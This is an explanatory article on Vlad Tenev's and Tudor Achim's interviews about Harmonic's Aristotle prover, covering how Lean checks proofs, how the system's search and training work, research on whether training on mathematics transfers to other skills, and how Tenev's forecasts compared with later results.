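# Vlad Tenev's interviews on AI, mathematics and verified reasoning

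## Background: Tenev, Harmonic and machine-checked proof

Vlad Tenev is the chief executive of Robinhood, an American retail brokerage, and the co-founder and executive chairman of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Since 2024, Tenev and his co-founder, Tudor Achim, have predicted on podcasts when AI would solve famous open problems and argued that the same kind of checking will spread from mathematics to software and science. Much of what they say depends on what a Lean check establishes.

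### The founders and the company

Tenev moved from Bulgaria to the United States at five, according to The Knowledge Project's *Inside the Mind of Robinhood Co-Founder Vlad Tenev* (2026). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence* (2026), he recalled that he entered Stanford with questions about string theory and that the physicists sent him to the mathematics department. He wrote an undergraduate thesis under the mathematician Larry Guth and began a PhD at UCLA, where Terence Tao taught his first-year analysis course.

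He left after that one year. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About...*, he cheerfully claimed "dropout status". The biography in Stanford Law School's *Vlad Tenev* lists a master's degree from UCLA, which fits with leaving a doctorate early. He co-founded Robinhood in 2013. So he has some graduate training but no career in research, although Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia hosts, introduces him as "an enormously talented mathematician".

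Achim is Harmonic's chief executive. According to his own page, *Tudor Achim*, he has also been a computer science PhD student at Stanford and co-founder and chief technology officer of Helm.ai, which makes self-driving software. He told Sequoia's hosts that he was discussing AI for theorem proving with a friend as early as 2015.

The two founded Harmonic in 2023, according to the timeline in Harmonic's *Building the world's most advanced reasoning engine*. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) gives 2024, but both founders' recollections match the company's date. Tenev attributes the timing to the releases of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and version 4 of Lean, which he says both came out around the time the company started. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Lean 4 was officially released that September, so his remark dates the founding only roughly.

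Achim's more technical explanation is that no AI system was good at proposing steps in a proof until language models improved. A Go-playing program chooses among a limited number of moves, whereas the next line of a proof could be almost anything. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Tenev named the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as a more personal motive. He imagined using a phone to photograph the conjecture on a chalkboard and getting back a verified proof.

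### The interviews

The main appearances, in order:

- 2024, Tenev with Patrick O'Shaughnessy: Invest Like the Best's *Navigating Robinhood's Evolution*. The first quarter of an hour or so concerns AI and mathematics, and most of the rest Robinhood.
- 2024, both founders with Sonya Huang and Pat Grady: Training Data, the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.
- July 2025, Tenev with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe: Cheeky Pint's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev on tokenizing private companies, changing the SEC*. Harmonic comes up in the last few minutes.
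- 27 August 2025, Tenev with Diane Brady and a co-host on the podcast Leadership Next: Fortune's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev says investing for a living could replace labor* (2025).
- 15 September 2025, Tenev with Jason Calacanis and colleagues: All-In (2025), with a closing segment on Harmonic.
- 18 February 2026, both founders with Nathan Labenz: The Cognitive Revolution, the most technical of the conversations.
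- 3 March 2026, Tenev with Shane Parrish: The Knowledge Project.
- 24 March 2026, both founders with Auren Hoffman: Summation with Auren Hoffman's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (2026).

The list starts a year after the founding, so what either man says in it about 2023 is recollection.

Some of the hosts had a financial stake in Tenev's companies. Sequoia led Harmonic's first large funding round in September 2024 and kept investing, including in the November 2025 round, which *Robinhood CEO's Math-Centric AI Firm Harmonic Hits $1.45B* (Alleyne, 2025) put at $120 million. It had already backed Tenev at Robinhood, in a partnership that Sequoia Capital's *Vlad Tenev* dates to 2018. Training Data, where Tenev made his most specific early forecasts, is therefore a conversation between a company and its investor. Calacanis had also invested in Robinhood, and described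 the investment on air.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft Research, as a tool for proving that software has the properties its developers want. Mathematicians took it up because a theorem and a program can have the same structure. Programs consist of functions, and each function has a type that specifies the kinds of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, such as two whole numbers in and one out. In Lean, a mathematical statement can also be a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type.

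Achim explained on Training Data that a function's input types are the theorem's assumptions and its output type is the conclusion. If someone writes a function of that type and it compiles (passes the checks a language makes before a program runs), the conclusion follows from the assumptions, without anyone having to run the function.

He gave Labenz a small example. Suppose A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. Then C is true. In Lean this could read:

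```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
    (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

The first line introduces three propositions. The second states the assumptions: `a` is a proof of A, `f` turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and `g` turns any proof of B into a proof of C. The conclusion, C, follows the last colon. The third line is the whole proof. Applying `f` to `a` yields a proof of B, and applying `g` to the result yields a proof of C. Lean would have rejected the file if the third line were `g a`, because `g` takes a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A.

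For anything longer, people mostly write tactics, which are commands that work backwards from the goal. The third line could equally be:

```
  by
    apply g
    apply f
    exact a
```

At the start the goal is C. The command `apply g` replaces it with B, since `g` turns a proof of B into one of C. Then `apply f` replaces B with A, and `exact a` supplies the proof of A, so no goal remains. Lean assembles the same expression, `g (f a)`, from these commands and passes it to the kernel.

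The kernel is the small core program that makes the final check. Labenz suggested a chess analogy, which Achim liked. In it, a theorem is a claim that one position can be reached from another, a proof is the list of moves, and the kernel checks each move against the rule book. Tactics, human authors and language models can be unreliable without harm, because whatever they produce must still pass the kernel's check.

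Achim's example needs only plain implication. The logic underneath Lean, the calculus of constructions, goes much further: a type can mention particular numbers, so that "a + b = b + a for all whole numbers a and b" is also a type. To this logic Lean adds three axioms, all of which Achim named:

- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Quotient soundness: when a mathematician decides to treat certain objects as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, the resulting objects really are equal.
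- Choice: given a non-empty set, one can choose an element from it.

Achim called the last of these uncontroversial, but it assumes more than that suggests. While picking an element from one non-empty set is harmless, Lean's axiom picks one from every non-empty type at once, without giving a rule for the choice. Mathematicians argued over that sort of assumption for decades in the early twentieth century. Nearly all of them accept it now, so the old dispute gives little reason to doubt a Lean proof.

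Serious proofs build on mathlib, an open-source library to which thousands of mathematicians and students have contributed, instead of starting from the axioms. Achim compared it to every mathematics textbook merged into one consistent volume. Once a theorem is in mathlib, later proofs can use it, much as a programmer calls a library function. When Labenz asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited the theorem already there. In 2024, Tenev said that the library had very little geometry and leaned towards the abstract.

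### What a successful check leaves open

A Lean file can compile without containing a valid proof. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets the file compile with a warning, and authors can also add axioms, including false ones. Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, so these gaps are easy to find. In *Aristotle: IMO-level Automated Theorem Proving*, the Harmonic Team (2025) counts a problem as solved only when the proof contains no such gaps or unsound axioms.

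It is much harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author meant, because the kernel checks the proof only against the statement, not against the author's intention. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. Someone who translates a problem involving subtraction into Lean without noticing this can end up with a valid proof of the wrong statement. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them.

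Tenev told Labenz that a successful check makes human verification unnecessary, "with the caveat" that the kernel has no bug and the author has set up the statement properly. He mentioned this in passing while speaking about the end of peer review, but the second condition deserves more attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. The certificates established that the proofs proved their Lean statements, but four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that nobody had yet confirmed that those statements matched the original problems.

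A mistake that makes a statement false tends to come to light, because no proof exists and a search may turn up a counterexample. Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written in this way while working through chapters of a Lean-based textbook by Tao. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is harder to catch, because the kernel accepts the proof and only a reader who understands both the problem and the Lean code will notice the error. That reader has far less to check, perhaps a few lines and the definitions behind them instead of hundreds of pages of argument.

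The problem grows with autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, because it can produce a statement that no person wrote. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, Harmonic's staff avoided this by translating the problem statements by hand.

### How the 2025 version of Aristotle worked

The system Harmonic entered for that olympiad consisted of a search for Lean proofs, an informal reasoner that suggested intermediate results, and a separate geometry program.

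The search works through goals in the same way as the tactic proof above. Each state consists of what remains to be proved and the facts available for proving it. A language model reads the state and proposes an action, usually one or more tactics with comments in English. Lean executes the action, which either fails or leads to new states. Since most proposals go nowhere, the program has to ration its effort, and for this the same model also scores how promising each state looks. Harmonic used a variant of a selection rule familiar from game-playing programs. In its standard form, the rule picks the action with the highest value of

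Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the current estimate of the action's value, P is the prior weight the model gives it, N counts the visits to the state, n counts the times the search has tried the action, and c is a constant. In Aristotle, P came from how often the model proposed the action when sampled repeatedly. An action that the model proposes often but the search has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks with each attempt.

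Proofs differ from board games because an action, such as arguing by cases, can split one goal into several that must all be proved. Only one action has to succeed to prove a given goal. The search therefore picks the most promising action and then works on the hardest of the goals it creates, since the action fails if any of them can't be proved. The search can also try to prove a goal's negation, and it drops the goal if that works. It merges states that differ only superficially, which turns the tree of possibilities into a graph.

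The Harmonic Team started from an existing language model and trained it further on proofs that the search had found. At the olympiad they ran a model with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and when it failed to solve a problem, they retrained it on its own attempts and tried again.

Search alone handles long arguments poorly, so the informal reasoner first drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It breaks the draft into lemmas (intermediate results) with short proofs, translates each lemma's statement into Lean, and corrects the translations using Lean's error messages. The search then attempts the lemmas before the main theorem, and can use any it has proved. If the theorem remains unproved, the reasoner gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved, keeps the good ones and suggests others.

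Achim told Labenz that the informal part, which produces these suggestions, "makes enormous quantities of mistakes" and should not be pictured as a very smart person planning the proof. One draft for the olympiad's fourth problem confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle kept the draft's idea and filled the gaps while formalizing the argument.

The arrangement tolerates this much error because a false lemma never gets a proof, and a true but mistranslated lemma is at worst useless. Neither can make the final result wrong, because every step from the main theorem's assumptions to its conclusion is checked. Only the statement of the main theorem has to be right, and at the olympiad people had written it.

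A program called Yuclid handled geometry. It runs outside Lean and follows the approach of AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google DeepMind system. It applies rules of deduction to a diagram, and algebra to the diagram's lengths and angles, until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. Achim called this sort of system "really a grinder". On a standard set of 30 olympiad problems, with diagrams prepared in advance, Yuclid took about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core to solve 17 and run out of new facts on the other 13.

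This describes only the 2025 system. In February 2026, Achim told Labenz that Aristotle already looked "quite different", with many of its parts consolidated.

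## 2023 to 2024: the case for teaching AI mathematics, and the first forecasts

Tenev announced Harmonic publicly in June 2024. Benzinga's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Announces Launch Of Harmonic AI Research Lab* quotes him defining mathematical superintelligence as AI with "mathematical reasoning capabilities greater than that of all humans". He presented it as a solution to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. He argued that people invented mathematics to settle what is true, so Harmonic would make it a "primitive" of its models. On Invest Like the Best on 13 August, Patrick O'Shaughnessy first asked him what mathematical superintelligence meant. Harmonic's founders gave a much fuller account in an episode of Sequoia's Training Data released on 24 September.

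### "Math is reasoning"

The phrase came from Pat Grady, one of the hosts, who described it as one of the founders' core beliefs. He said they also held a belief he considered contrarian, that a developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics should teach it mathematics directly. The larger AI companies mostly expected the skill to emerge as their models grew.

Achim answered that mathematics is how people model everything from atoms to black holes, and that it lets them agree on ground rules and derive conclusions from them. People who become very good at it tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, and Harmonic was betting that the same would hold for AI. Tenev gave his own career as an example. He had taken perhaps one computer science class at Stanford, but when he became an entrepreneur five years later, he found code and contracts easy to pick up because their logic was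 simple compared with abstract algebra. Achim added that it was an "open secret" in the industry that training a model on a lot of code makes it much better on reasoning tests, and he expected mathematics to help more.

Tenev and Achim disagreed about how far the benefit of teaching AI mathematics would extend. Achim promised a system that would be very good at science and engineering, though it "might not immediately write the world's best history essays". Tenev thought the benefit would extend to history essays too, since mathematics had helped him write great ones, but Achim didn't commit either way.

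Tenev's career is weak evidence that learning mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning, even in people. Someone who gets into Stanford and then into a doctoral programme at UCLA would probably have learned to read a contract quickly whatever he had studied. Achim's remark about people who are good at mathematics has the same problem, because general ability would produce the same pattern. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite work in cognitive neuroscience on how mathematics strengthens reasoning in people, but they treat the same claim about language models as an open question. For Lean in particular, the survey *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025) lists few studies of whether students who learn such a tool get better at proofs on paper. One small study found that they did, but going from Lean to proofs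 on paper is a much shorter step than going from algebra to contracts.

The argument from science shows only that a physicist needs mathematics, not that mathematics is enough, since a model also has to know some physics.

Achim's point about code had published support by then. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a model trained with code to one trained without it, and the first did better on most reasoning tasks. But that model had also been trained on more data, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). They held the total amount of data fixed and varied the share of code from none to 90%. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with formally structured output, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or factual knowledge.

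Achim's extrapolation to mathematics assumes that code helps models reason because it is rigorous, which is also unclear. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately altered code in 3,331 experiments. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real programs. Even corrupted code with misleading signals stayed competitive if it kept its surface patterns.

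### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Researchers have since tested the claim directly and found that the result depends heavily on how the model learns. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) taught one open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, the same mathematics in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for those with the right answer. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6% and left its ability to follow instructions intact, at about 70%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the programming score and cut instruction-following to about 42%.

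This is good news for Harmonic, whose method is a form of reinforcement learning. It also suggests why Tenev's experience is a poor guide to how models learn. The same problems can broaden a model's abilities or damage them, depending on the training method, and that choice has no obvious counterpart at school. Imitation is not always harmful, however. Zhou and colleagues found that imitating short worked solutions often hurt general reasoning, but a model that imitated just 817 long, self-checking solutions improved by about a tenth on tests of science and logic.

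The gains outside mathematics are uneven. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from the same family. Training on mathematics added 9 percentage points on science questions, 9 on logic problems and 4 on puzzles. Training directly on each of those subjects added 27, 77 and 27 points, respectively.

Even the 9-point gain in science may overstate the benefit of training on mathematics. The model began at 10.7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among four options gives 25%, so part of what it learned may have been how to present an answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, started from the same model and measured 43.4% both before and after training it on mathematics. Huan and colleagues' larger model did improve on GPQA, from 42.6% to 57.7%.

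Yin and colleagues also compared training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat, the comparison that matters most for the idea that mathematics is special. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems raised a programming score by 24 points, and so did training on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies. The chat-trained model also nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on mathematics. One possible explanation, which Yang and colleagues suspect, is that these models have already absorbed a great deal of mathematics and code from their original training data, and that almost any reinforcement learning brings it out. The results in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) fit this explanation, since mathematics, code and science gain from training in other subjects, while subjects that are rarer in the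 original data gain little.

Achim's caution looks wiser on the history essay. In a standard comparison of open-ended answers, Yin and colleagues' mathematics-trained model won 30% of the time, compared with 61% for the chat-trained model and 4% for the untrained one. Training on mathematics therefore helped with writing, but much less than training on chat did.

Some results conflict. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training made a model worse at code, whereas Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found that it helped. All of this work used fairly small models, and most of it used problems with a checkable final answer instead of formal proofs. Thełnearest work to Harmonic's approach is *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), in which reinforcement learning against symbolic checkers raised accuracy on school mathematics problems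 from 83% to 88% and imitation alone had no effect. But that is transfer within mathematics. Achim bet that training on Lean proofs would carry over to science and engineering, and none of these experiments tested that.

### The training loop

Cade Metz visited Harmonic for a New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don’t make stuff up?* (2024), and watched Achim give Aristotle a puzzle about a 10-by-10 table of numbers. The puzzle was whether the largest of the row minimums can exceed the smallest of the column maximums. It can't, because any row and column cross at some cell, and the number there is at least the row's minimum and at most the column's maximum. Aristotle answered "no", as a chatbot might have, but it also supplied a proof that a computer could check, which made its answer safe to use as training data.

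As the founders described it on Training Data, the loop runs as follows:

1. A collection of AI agents attempts a large number of problems, very simple ones at first.
2. Lean checks each attempted proof.
3. The system trains on what the checks reveal, above all on the proofs that passed.
4. The improved system attempts harder problems, and its successes become the next round of data.

Harmonic's later paper, *Aristotle*, gives some of these details for the 2025 system. The problems came from open-source collections and Harmonic's own data. There were too many to translate into Lean by hand, so a program translated them, using Lean's responses to judge and correct the results. The Harmonic Team discarded proofs that were too trivial to teach the model anything. They also treated intermediate goals the search had proved as separate theorems, so one long proof could yield many examples. To teach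 the model which positions were promising, they showed it goals the search had proved alongside nearby goals the search had refuted or failed to prove after much effort.

Achim said that Harmonic could use almost nothing but synthetic data, which is data made by an AI to train an AI. Mathlib's contributors prove advanced theorems in a general and compact style, which is a poor model for someone working through a problem. Tenev added that AI would have to get good at formalizing subjects nobody had formalized. He said this would "certainly" happen within several years, and imagined a system translating a description of baseball players throwing balls to each other into Lean on the fly.

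Tenev compared the plan to the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Tenev said that internet text was running out and that its quality limited how clever a model trained on it could become. Achim thought mathematics had an advantage over board games because it has "no upper bound", whereas a Go program can't improve beyond perfect play.

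The comparison leaves out that a Go program playing itself always has an opponent of the right strength, while a theorem prover needs somebody to supply problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The 2025 Aristotle was closer to AlphaGo in that it started from a language model pretrained on existing text and worked through a large stock of collected problems.

Tenev proposed sorting problems by difficulty according to how many lines of Lean their solutions take. A system could break a big problem into chunks that each need fewer lines, get good at those, and work upwards. Line count is a reasonable measure of size but a weaker measure of difficulty, because a short proof can be very hard to find and nobody knows a proof's length before it is written. The count also depends on who wrote the proof and on what is already in mathlib, where a hard theorem takes one line to cite. Aristotle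 shortens its proofs after finding them, which changes the count.

Achim was more cautious than his co-founder about how smoothly the loop would run. He said Lean reports whether a proof is correct, but not whether a failed attempt was getting closer. He was partly too pessimistic, because Lean also reports where a proof first goes wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used this information to score the steps before the first error in a failed proof differently from the error and everything after it, on the grounds that steps depending on an error can't count. This usually worked better than rewarding only complete proofs. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of a standard test set that one prover solved rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, though it made no progress on a harder set.

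A proof step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion. Suppose the goal is to prove C, and a known result is that D implies C. Lean accepts D as the new goal even if D is false and the proof can't be completed from there. Because Lean's check doesn't measure how close a proof is to completion, Aristotle's model learns to score positions itself.

When asked what would set the pace, Achim said energy, because more energy allows more attempts in parallel. He started to say there was no rate-limiting step, then corrected himself and said there were "a bunch", but no fundamental constraint.

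The loop can run only where something can check the answers. Angela Fan, a research scientist at Meta, told Metz that "once you step out of the mathematical realm, things are very different", because there is often no absolute right or wrong to learn from. David Silver of Google DeepMind agreed that this was a problem but thought a system could check its claims against measurements of the physical world.

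### The forecasts

All the dates are Tenev's, and he gave most of them in a joking "lightning round" at the end of the episode. Several concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. One of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

| Event | Tenev's date | His hedge or condition |
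|---|---|---|
| Harmonic wins the IMO | 2024 | "Maybe" |
| AI solves a Millennium problem without human help | 2029 | "I would guess" |
| People and AI solve one together | 2028 | "I could see" |
| Navier–Stokes | 2026 | "Might be" |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2029 | "I'll give you 2029" |
| Models reach the 99.99th percentile in mathematics | Within a year | "Probably" |
| AI rivals Terence Tao | "A couple of years" | "I think" |

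Achim gave no dates. On the olympiad he said "soon", and he repeated it when Grady suggested 2025. Tenev's "maybe 2024" is odd, because the episode came out two months after that year's contest. He mentions Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model released in late June 2024, so he was recording a few weeks before the olympiad at the earliest. Forecasters expected a longer wait, though their question was only about open-source AI. In October 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026.

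Tenev's dates for the Millennium problems are hard to reconcile. He first said 2029. When Grady replied that he had heard 2028, Tenev asked whether they meant AI alone or AI with people, and accepted 2028 for AI with people. Achim then asked whether they were discussing an easy problem or a hard one, which led to the dates for Navier–Stokes and Riemann. But Navier–Stokes is a Millennium problem, so if it might be solved in 2026, the first Millennium problem might be too. Most likely, 2026 was an optimistic possibility and 2028 or 2029 was his actual expectation. The optimistic date proved correct when OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, as Scientific American reported.

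His forecast of 2029 for AI working alone was bold but not eccentric. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of success before 2030. Only 14 people had made forecasts, and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

Earlier in the conversation, Tenev had cited a Metaculus forecast of a 43% chance that the next Millennium problem would be solved by AI, or by a person with significant help from AI. He called it an underestimate. He said that if a human solved the next one, it would have to be very soon, and that the one after that would "for sure" be "probably" significantly solved by AI. The Metaculus question, posted in 2020 by a user called isinlor, is titled *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* The title doesn't mention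 people with help from AI. Tenev's version is broader and so more likely to come true, which may partly explain why his estimate was higher. The forecast was lower afterwards, at 40% in December 2024 and 38% in November 2025.

Tenev was optimistic because he thought computers were good at what Tao does, which is to absorb many papers and find connections between them that other leading mathematicians miss. He expected AI to be able to settle the Riemann hypothesis or prove it undecidable.

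The last two rows of the table come from Tenev's answer to Sonya Huang, who had asked about human-level or superhuman reasoning "more broadly defined". He narrowed the question to solving mathematics problems. He never said which population his 99.99th percentile referred to. Someone at that level in the general public is a strong student, while a mathematician at that level among other mathematicians is somebody like Tao. On whether Tao would agree with the forecast, Tenev said, "I think so, yeah. I don't know."

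Sequoia Capital wrote in its summary of the episode that both founders were optimistic about AI solving major open problems, potentially including Millennium Prize Problems, within "5-10 years". That range extends to 2034, much later than anything Tenev had predicted for mathematics, and Achim never offered such a timetable. Tenev did say "5, 10 years" in the conversation, but about verified software.

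### What would be left for mathematicians

Tenev said mathematicians were split over AI, with the younger ones more enthusiastic. He thought mathematics might follow the path of chess: people and AI would get good results together, perhaps for a long time, until the AI became so good that human suggestions only made its results worse. He wasn't sure mathematics would go that far. A friend, a young MIT professor, wasn't worried because the field had changed before: mathematicians at royal courts used to solve quadratic equations by hand and feared for their jobs when calculating machines arrived.

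Tenev argued that people would always be involved because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis in the first place. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, so this example gives mathematicians today little to do. Achim described a larger role for them. With enormous computing power available for mathematics, they would decide which problems to use it on and how to interpret the results, including the failures.

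Achim also expected AI to go on to problems much harder than the Riemann hypothesis, so hard that it is "almost like beyond us" to write them down. That is difficult to reconcile with his prediction that people will choose the problems, since they could hardly choose ones they can barely write down.

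## 2025 to 2026: results in mathematics and the test of the forecasts

### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, a year later than Tenev's forecast of "maybe 2024", Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the olympiad by solving five of the six problems. At seven points each, that is 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same score.

Those two companies' systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, so people had to mark them. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Aristotle wrote its proofs in Lean, and Lean's kernel checked them. A Lean proof passes or fails, so Aristotle couldn't earn partial credit as a contestant can, but nobody had to judge whether a gap in an argument was serious. *When AI Learned to Prove* (Kumar, 2026) describes the result as "requiring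 zero human checking". That is true of the proofs but not of the problem statements, which Harmonic's staff had translated by hand.

In All-In's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev on tokenizing stocks*, Tenev agreed that Aristotle was the only formal system to win gold. The timeline kept by Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, is consistent with this. It lists gold for Aristotle and silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, which also used Lean. Google DeepMind had won silver in 2024 with a formal system, AlphaProof, and then switched to proofs written in prose. Tenev told Labenz that he was sure the company had run AlphaProof again in 2025 and that "maybe it just didn't do as well".

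All three gold-level systems missed problem six, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of a 2025-by-2025 grid. On The Cognitive Revolution, Tenev said the problem was "probably 5x harder even for humans", had many steps, and needed a kind of spatial reasoning that is difficult to encode formally. The last reason can only explain Aristotle's failure, since the other two systems didn't have to encode anything formally. The problem's difficulty is the better explanation for all three. Tenev expected problem six to be solved soon. He said problems three and five would probably have been well beyond most models a year earlier.

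### Erdős Problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean statement of problem 124, and it returned a proof without further help. Tenev announced, "Vibe proving is here," and added that the problem had been open for nearly 30 years.

The problem goes back to a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. Choose different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, such that

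1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of each number's powers, with each entry used at most once. The difficulty depends on whether the list includes the zeroth powers, which all equal 1.

If it does, the proof is short. For any entry x greater than 1, the formula for a geometric series shows that the powers of dᵢ smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(dᵢ − 1). Summing over all the dᵢ and using the condition above shows that the entries smaller than x add up to at least x − 1. A known result, Brown's criterion, then guarantees that the list produces every positive whole number.

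The 1996 paper asked about lists without the 1s and required that the chosen numbers have no common factor. Without the 1s, the same estimate guarantees only x − 1 − r when the fractions add up to exactly 1, so the argument fails. Tao explained afterwards that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. Aristotle had proved the easier version. Alexeev readily agreed that it had solved "a" version and not "the" version.

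Tenev's "nearly 30 years" therefore applies to the question Aristotle didn't answer. Aristotle's result was still a real, if small, achievement, because apparently nobody had noticed that the easier version followed from a known result, and Aristotle found and formalized the argument by itself. But it is weak evidence of how Aristotle would do on a problem that specialists had tried hard to solve.

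Achim was more careful when he spoke to Labenz three months later. He said users had solved Erdős problems that had been open for thirty or forty years, but he placed open conjectures on a scale from those that "nobody really cares" about to the Millennium problems. According to the show notes for Summation with Auren Hoffman, Aristotle helped increase the number of formally verified Erdős problems tenfold in a few months. That count can include formal versions of existing proofs.

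### Why long proofs would have to be formal

Achim said Harmonic began with a thought experiment in 2023. Models were then doing high-school mathematics poorly, a year after doing elementary-school mathematics poorly. He imagined someone asking a model ten years later to prove the Riemann hypothesis and getting 100,000 pages that "you might as well throw in the trash", because they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could understand them.

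The founders expected formal output to make such a proof trustworthy and digestible, and to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Achim told Labenz that both hypotheses had "been proven out".

Tenev used smaller numbers, picturing a world five years on in which AI wrote proofs of 5,000 pages instead of five or ten, and asked who would review them. He wanted checking time not to grow in proportion to a proof's complexity. On Cheeky Pint he had used Fermat's Last Theorem as his example, saying that mathematicians took two years to certify the proof. His case would have been stronger if he had added that reviewers found a serious gap in the proof Andrew Wiles announced in 1993, and that Wiles needed about a year, and help from Richard Taylor, to repair it.

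Achim called the debate between formal and informal methods "settled", while Tenev said only that it was "becoming even more clear that the future is formal". Achim allowed that informal methods might help in training a model, but he ruled out a return to a world "where it's just informal". Even that was a bold claim in February 2026, given that two of the three gold-level systems had written in prose.

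### The forecasts of 2025 and early 2026

Tenev's forecasts got vaguer after 2024. In July 2025 he told Collison that Aristotle had overtaken him at solving mathematics problems and that "probably another 10X" would get it to something like superintelligence. He didn't specify what would increase tenfold or when. He also said that, as he understood it, mathematicians generally think "we're not even close" to proving the Riemann hypothesis and that someone would have to invent new mathematics to do it. Collison gave the only date in the exchange when he joked about Tenev launching a Riemann proof at a 2027 product event.

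He gave no date on All-In that September either, but he defined mathematical superintelligence as reasoning beyond "any individual human researcher". That standard is easier to meet than the one he gave in 2024, "all humans", which could mean everyone combined.

In February 2026 Labenz asked whether progress would continue smoothly up to the Millennium problems or stall until someone had a new idea. Both founders saw a smooth exponential so far, and neither gave a year. The Summation show notes, from March, include the line "How the first Millennium Prize problem will be solved by 2027-2028" but don't attribute the forecast to either man. "First" presumably means the first for AI, since Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–2003. If the forecast was Tenev's, he had moved his 2024 dates forward by about a year.

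### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The first solution came less than six months after that episode. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. Individual terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine explained that this smoothness matters because the prize problem asks about well-behaved forces, and mathematicians had sometimes used ungainly ones to make fluids misbehave.

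How much human help the system had depends on what counts as help. The official problem offers four statements, two in which the fluid's motion stays smooth and two in which it can break down. OpenAI's staff gave different statements to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. In response, staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the groups' most useful insights and share them between groups. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

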